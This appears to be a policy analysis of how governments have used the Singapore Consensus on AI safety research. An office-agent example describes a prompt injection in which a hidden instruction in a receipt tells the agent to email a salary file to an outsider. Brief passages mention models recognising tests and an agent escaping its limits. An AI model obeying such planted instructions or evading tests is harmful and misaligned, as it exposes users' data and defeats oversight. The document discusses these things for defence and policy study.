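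Testing has fewer established methods, and multi-agent stability is among the newest of the ten principles. The Singapore Consensus says both multi-agent systems and supply chains still need research. An agent's supply chain includes the outside tools it uses, the written descriptions of those tools, and the stored information it relies on. An attacker who changes a tool's description can change what the agent does without modifying the agent itself. A supplier may also alter a tool after a company has approved it. Current practice treats tools as fixed, so a single check before use can miss both problems.

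An established principle does no good if people ignore it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in 2026, can run directly on a person's computer with all that person's permissions. Huawei Cloud warns that an attacker who takes over the agent controls the whole machine, and it advises users not to save time by granting every permission with one click. The agent's developer can't make users follow this advice. Model developers, agent developers, cloud companies and users each control part of the system, so each can leave safeguards to the others.

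### An office agent under two principles

A company might ask an agent to add up a month's travel receipts and email the total to the finance department. The employee who starts the agent can open 50 shared folders and email anyone, and the quickest setup gives the agent the same access. Under least privilege, the agent can read only the folder with the receipts and email only the finance department's address, and it loses this access when the task ends.

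If a criminal sends in a receipt with a hidden instruction to email the salary file to an outside address, the model may follow it, since such attacks often succeed. But the agent has no access to the salary file, and the mail system rejects the outside address. The company can get this protection without any advance in AI, but someone has to set the permissions.

Least privilege does not prevent mistakes within the agent's permissions. The agent could still copy employees' home addresses from the receipts into its email, and a company that checked only whether the total was right would miss this. The web page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also summarises a joint test for such failures by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. The institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks, including some in office work and customer service,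 and found that agents could complete a task and still mishandle data.

Multi-agent stability is harder to achieve. The company now has one agent read the receipts, a second check the claims and a third pay them, each with only the access it needs. The first agent mistakes a hotel bill of 45,000 yen for one of 45,000 dollars. The second, which uses the same model, makes the same mistake and approves the claim, and the third pays it. This happens without an attacker or any agent exceeding its permissions.

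If the first agent misreads 2 per cent of 10,000 receipts, it makes 200 errors. A checker that catches 90 per cent of them lets 20 wrong payments through. A checker that shares the first agent's weaknesses and catches only 20 per cent lets 160 through. The company might never learn this from testing each agent separately, because the checker could do well on ordinary errors but badly on the ones the first agent tends to make.

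The company can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve large payments and by using ordinary software to check currencies. It has to test the agents together to find out how they fail together. It can do this while it runs all three, but if its bank later replaces the paying agent with the bank's own, the bank may refuse a joint test to protect its commercial secrets.

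## How governments have used the document

Governments have clearly used the Singapore Consensus to convene meetings and support speeches. There is little evidence that it has affected research funding, joint tests of AI systems, or rules and standards, even in Singapore, whose officials organised the process and helped write the text.

A government that sends an official to a meeting has not endorsed the text that follows, and a policy that resembles the text may have come from somewhere else. For example, techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates the institute's agenda on the risks of advanced AI to 6 May 2025, two days before Singapore published the first edition of the Consensus. Some influence ran the other way, since *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists priorities from the UK institute and from NIST, the US standards agency, among its sources.

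### What ministers agreed to

Euronews (2025) reported that "leaders from 11 countries" attended the first Singapore meeting. "Leaders" suggests senior politicians, but the Consensus mentions only "participants", who contributed as individuals.

A month later, on 28 May 2025, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, chaired a closed-door meeting where ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations discussed the Singapore Consensus. Teo (2025), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, said that morning that it would "form the basis" of their discussion and shape her own thinking about policy. Teo (2025), in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, reported that participants had acknowledged it as "an important document to drive future global conversations".

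That sentence is the closest thing to a joint endorsement by several governments, but it is a weak one. A meeting's chair writes such a summary, and nobody else has to sign it. Teo's summary does not name the 18 participants. It records that they "appreciated" hearing about the three areas of research, not that they adopted them as national priorities. The participants also stressed the need for joint research with government funding, but the summary mentions no sums or projects.

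Singapore has its own reasons to keep convening scientists. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) compared AI to aviation. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but it runs a large airport, so it has to care whether aircraft are safe. Similarly, it expects to depend on AI models that foreign companies build. Hosting scientists gives a small country some influence over how those companies and their governments think about safety.

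### The leaders' statements of September and October 2026

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, is the most senior official to cite the Consensus. He did so on 28 October 2026 at an online meeting on frontier AI with 22 countries and the European Commission. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that Wong wanted new safeguards to build on existing efforts, and gives the Consensus and a UN scientific panel as examples. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* calls the Consensus "a useful foundation" in a paraphrase of Wong, so the phrase may not be his.

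Wong's main proposal was a small, voluntary trial of incident reporting. Countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. He wanted to include near misses. For example, a hospital might stop an AI agent just before it emails patients' records to the wrong address. Nobody is harmed, so the hospital may not have to report it, but other hospitals may be using the same agent.

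Without common categories, countries could misread one another's figures. If one country counts only actual harm and reports 10 cases, while another also counts near misses and reports 200, the totals don't show which has the safer systems.

The proposal fits the Consensus well. The 2026 edition lists shared incident reporting among the priorities that apply to every policy area, and countries can begin it without any scientific breakthrough. But Wong's more immediate source was a joint statement on frontier AI that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had launched on 21 September. It already called for shared reporting of serious incidents. Wong and the leaders of Canada and Australia were among its more than 20 early signatories, and another 11 leaders had endorsed it by the October meeting.

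According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, the September statement calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards, and on UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. CNA's report doesn't mention the Consensus.

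These demands overlap heavily with the research agenda, but they depend on methods that the Consensus describes as unfinished. Countries could require testing now, but current tests can't rule out a harmful capability. Countries could also disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because measurements can be as uncertain as METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposed institution would therefore need research as well as legal powers.

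Singapore's other ministers have made similar points without citing the Consensus, at least in press reports. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) covers a speech that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, gave three days after the launch of the September statement. Tan wanted countries to agree on credible ways to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should apply and how to report incidents. He may have taken these ideas from the Consensus, but they were common by then.

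### Citations by other governments

No policy paper from the UK, the European Union or China is known to cite the Consensus by name, though a more thorough search might find one. Some official activities overlap with the Consensus without being a response to it. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Singapore-EU declaration to strengthen collaboration on AI safety* describes an agreement of 20 November 2024 between the EU and Singapore to evaluate general-purpose models jointly and develop new benchmarks. Both are priorities in the Consensus, but the agreement came five months before the first Singapore meeting.

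*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the US research institute MIRI, collects signs of China's willingness to cooperate. It quotes President Xi Jinping calling for "a consensus-based global governance framework". Xi was describing how states should reach agreement, and the quoted passage does not refer to the Singapore Consensus, though the word "consensus" could suggest that it does. He also called for measures to "forestall loss of control", a concern that appears in the Singapore Consensus and many other texts.

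It is unclear whether policy papers from Japan, South Korea, India, the United States, the UN or the international network of AI safety institutes cite the Consensus. Staff from the Japanese and South Korean institutes, India's information technology ministry and the UN Development Programme contributed to the 2026 edition, so these bodies at least know about it. Neither edition lists any contributor with a US federal affiliation. American contributors came mainly from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, which can't make commitments for the US government.

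The same question is open for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from IMDA, the Singaporean agency that organised the Consensus, call the Consensus "a common language for international collaboration" that could help ASEAN members coordinate research and regulation. Singapore is well placed to promote it because it chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance. But the officials say ASEAN's existing AI guides adapt global principles such as the OECD's, and they don't credit the Consensus. The article appeared on the OECD's AI policy site with a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the OECD's views.

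### Research money

In her speech to the second Singapore meeting, Teo said that she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the global research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. This is the best evidence that the Consensus has attracted money, but she named no funder, amount or project, and she spoke of offers rather than grants. She hoped that the projects would be a way "to move us from dialogue to action", which suggests that a year after the first edition there had been more dialogue than action.

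Singapore funds AI safety research. In February 2026 Teo said that the government had set aside money under its National AI R&D Plan, which treats responsible AI as an area of fundamental research. She mentioned the Consensus in the same answer, but as a separate activity. Singapore also funds the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it has designated as its AI safety institute. The centre already had that role in 2024, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*.

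A funder can also cite the Consensus without changing its plans. Suppose an agency announces $10 million for research on the security of AI agents and says the funding is based on the Consensus. If it had already planned to spend $9 million on the same subject, the document led it to add at most $1 million. To measure the document's influence, one would need to know what the agency intended to fund before reading it.

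### Priorities sorted by policy area

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus adds a note intended to make the document easier for funders and officials to use. The note groups the research priorities under seven policy areas. The main text is organized around the engineering of AI systems, so someone worried about child abuse images would have to look in the chapters on risk assessment, training and resilience. The note lists those entries together, with their section numbers. Its stated purpose is to inform research funding, standards and international coordination.

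The table gives examples from each area. Its two right-hand columns are an interpretation, because the note does not divide tasks between funders and standards bodies.

| Policy area | Work that needs research funding | Work that needs common standards or procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of AI's ability to attack, and tools that help defenders | Shared reports of serious incidents |
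| Biological and chemical security | Studies of how much AI helps an attacker | Risk thresholds, shared data filters and screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Safeguards that survive changes to a model | Common filters, watermarks and labels |
| Mental health and consumer protection | Trials of AI's effects on users, and ways to measure flattery | Procedures for escalating concerns and reporting incidents |
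| AI agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions, and tests of several agents together | Ways to identify and authenticate agents |
| Open-weight models | Methods that reliably remove dangerous abilities | Tests for harmful retraining before release |
| Loss of control | Tests that still work when a model recognises them, and checks on AI overseers | Clear red lines and secure access for independent evaluators |

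Every area needs agreed risk thresholds, secure access for outside evaluators, better safety procedures inside companies, and computer hardware that lets a company or state prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its secrets.

The note is most useful where it identifies what limits progress in a field. Child safety mainly lacks standards and adoption, so a standards body can start work on common filters and labels. For open-weight models, the obstacle is the lack of effective ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A standard for today's unlearning methods would be premature because attackers can still undo them, so a developer could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

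Teo warned that poorly targeted rules could give citizens a "false promise" that the government had protected them. The contributors thought watermarks mainly needed common standards and wider adoption, but three months before the second Singapore meeting, Teo was still asking whether watermarking was the right approach. Singapore had meanwhile chosen a remedy that needs no watermark, a law requiring online services to remove harmful content once someone reports it to them.

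The Singapore Consensus does not rank the seven areas, set budgets or assign tasks to particular standards bodies. Governments have to make those choices, and politics will affect them. Teo wanted Southeast Asian countries to start with harmful images and cybersecurity because ministers already face questions about them. If the discussion stayed theoretical, she said, "we risk losing my colleagues' attention". He Ruimin, Singapore's chief AI officer, spoke at the same event as Tan and judged that criminals using capable models are probably a worse danger today than AI escaping control, according to The Straits Times. Both views are compatible with the Consensus, as is the view that loss of control should come first, so a government can cite the document to support almost any order of priorities.

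### Joint testing and rules

Singapore's AI safety institute has tested models with other countries on topics that the Consensus covers. The institute describes a 2026 exercise in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries used English and regional languages to try to make AI applications leak data. They found that security was inconsistent and protection across languages was inadequate. The institute has also tested agents with its South Korean counterpart.

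Singapore AISI's descriptions of the tests do not credit the Consensus, although both projects look like ways of carrying out its requests for safety tests in many languages and benchmarks that reflect what agents do in real work. Singapore had its own practical reason to test regional languages, because businesses there serve customers across Southeast Asia. An earlier exercise of the same kind also brought in experts from China, India, Japan and South Korea. The IMDA officials present it as one of Singapore's regional initiatives, not as a result of the Consensus.

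The dates are a greater problem for the claim that the Consensus has shaped rules. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, Teo (2026) discusses both the Consensus and Singapore's governance framework for AI agents. The government launched that framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with examples from companies such as PwC and Workday. The contributors' ten-principle report on agents came out in July and draws on Singapore's official guidance. The government's framework therefore helped shape the scientists' report, though the scientists may also have influenced the government during the May meeting.

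Singapore's plan to accredit independent AI testers is more likely to have drawn on the Consensus. The Consensus treats outside audits as important for managing risk, and Teo announced the plan in her speech to the second Singapore meeting. But the reason she gave was that businesses want to test the AI systems they use and don't know which testers to trust. Accreditation can show them whether a tester is competent and follows a known procedure, but it can't make the available tests better at detecting rare or hidden behaviour.

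### Areas where rivals might cooperate

The contributors argue that even rivals have an interest in sharing some safety research. They cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which examines the risks to governments of doing so. Joint research could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, or reveal secrets about other technology, such as the computer systems that run a country's infrastructure.

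In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Sharing was possible because both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect. For instance, training models on people's ratings made them both safer and more useful.

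Bucknall and colleagues applied their four concerns to four areas of research.

| Area | Why rivals could share it | What a government might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | They can confirm claims without revealing new abilities | Inspectors may learn how a data centre protects itself, or a rival may build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | They mostly write down what all sides already know | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
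| Shared infrastructure | Many testing platforms contain nothing secret | A rival may use shared computing power to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false answers need no sensitive information | Methods that draw out a model's full abilities may also help a rival improve its models |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they did not advise against cooperating on the latter two. They use "verification" more broadly than the Consensus does, to include checking whether a country has kept an agreement, for example by confirming how much computing power it used to train a model.

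The Singapore contributors give a more optimistic summary. They list certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation, but don't mention that the paper found evaluations harder to cooperate on. The word "certain" explains part of the difference, since testing whether a chatbot answers accurately in Thai reveals little, while testing whether it can attack a power grid may require details of the grid. The paper isn't independent support either, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, co-wrote it, and Bucknall contributed to that edition.

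Rival countries can find a subject politically suitable for cooperation before the technology for it is ready. Bucknall and colleagues describe secure methods of checking computer hardware as "nascent", although the first edition of the Consensus presented the remaining obstacles to such hardware mainly as engineering problems. If Bucknall and colleagues are right, countries may agree to verify limits on computing power and then find that they have no reliable way to do it. Protocols have a different weakness. They record what people already know, so a protocol for testing models will have the same faults as existing tests.

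Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua University, said at the forum where Tan spoke that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it isn't a physical object that inspectors can easily see, according to The Straits Times. This helps explain the interest in chips and data centres, which are physical. But counting a country's chips doesn't show inspectors what someone does with a copied model.

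### What American and Chinese participation produced

People from American and Chinese organisations helped write both editions, so the document is a small piece of shared work, but it is difficult to show that it led to further joint work. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, in which parties state shared views or pursue common goals separately, and collaboration, in which they work together on something. Agreement on research priorities, once the text is finished, is coordination. The joint tests by Singapore and South Korea are collaboration, but those countries aren't strategic rivals, so their success is weak evidence of whether the United States and China could do the same.

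American and Chinese researchers also worked together long before the Consensus. In 2017, China overtook the UK as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers had no foreign co-author. A new joint paper by researchers from the two countries might therefore have nothing to do with the Consensus.

The US and Chinese governments had cooperated less. Before the first Singapore meeting, they held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents agreed that November that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues also suggested a common definition of an "AI incident", close to what Wong proposed 18 months later. Incident reporting could usefully test the argument about mutual interest, because a country can describe how an agent escaped its limits without handing over the model.

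In her speeches about the Consensus, Teo doesn't mention any project that American and Chinese researchers started because of it. Such a project may exist, but Singapore's government would have had good reason to announce it.

### What happens to the cautions

The Singapore Consensus qualifies many of its claims about how well safety methods work. Officials keep some of this caution, but texts promoting the document tend to omit it. Singapore AISI's announcement of 8 May 2025 says that over 100 of "the best global minds" had met to "demonstrate consensus" on research priorities. It does not indicate that the priorities include problems nobody knows how to solve.

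Twenty days later, Teo was franker at the technology summit, saying that "AI Safety Science still has quite some way to go" and could not yet deal with AI's risks effectively and comprehensively. This is close to the first edition's judgement that the science of trustworthy AI does not fully cover all risks. The announcement and the speech are both official Singaporean texts from the same month, so they probably differ more because of their purpose than because of any disagreement. The announcement promoted an event, while Teo was explaining why Singapore regulates AI step by step.

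The IMDA officials' article is closer to the announcement. *Strengthening global AI Safety* credits the Consensus with bringing "operational clarity" to the OECD's principles and describes it as a roadmap for developing AI systems "in accordance with international best practices". This is too generous, because a research agenda can identify for a ministry which methods for testing dangerous abilities need work, but it can't supply best practices that scientists haven't yet developed. An official who read only the article might expect the Consensus to contain instructions that are ready to use.

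In February 2026 Teo argued for using imperfect testing tools while recognising their shortcomings. She wanted ordinary users to be able to rely on AI products as they rely on furniture that a shop has tested, but admitted, "We're not there yet". In May she said that "much work and international cooperation" would be needed before anyone could be assured of safety by design. According to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, she also acknowledged that much about AI's risks remains unknown.

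Teo's caution that AI safety "has some way to go" applies to the field as a whole. The speeches don't distinguish methods that mainly need wider adoption from those that still need basic research, though that distinction would affect a budget or a law.

Officials can also cite the agreement before its details are settled. On 20 May 2026 Teo told her audience that Bengio and other scientists had "just updated" the Consensus at that week's meeting, but the new edition is dated July. Her audience could learn that eminent scientists had agreed, but not which methods they trusted until the text came out.
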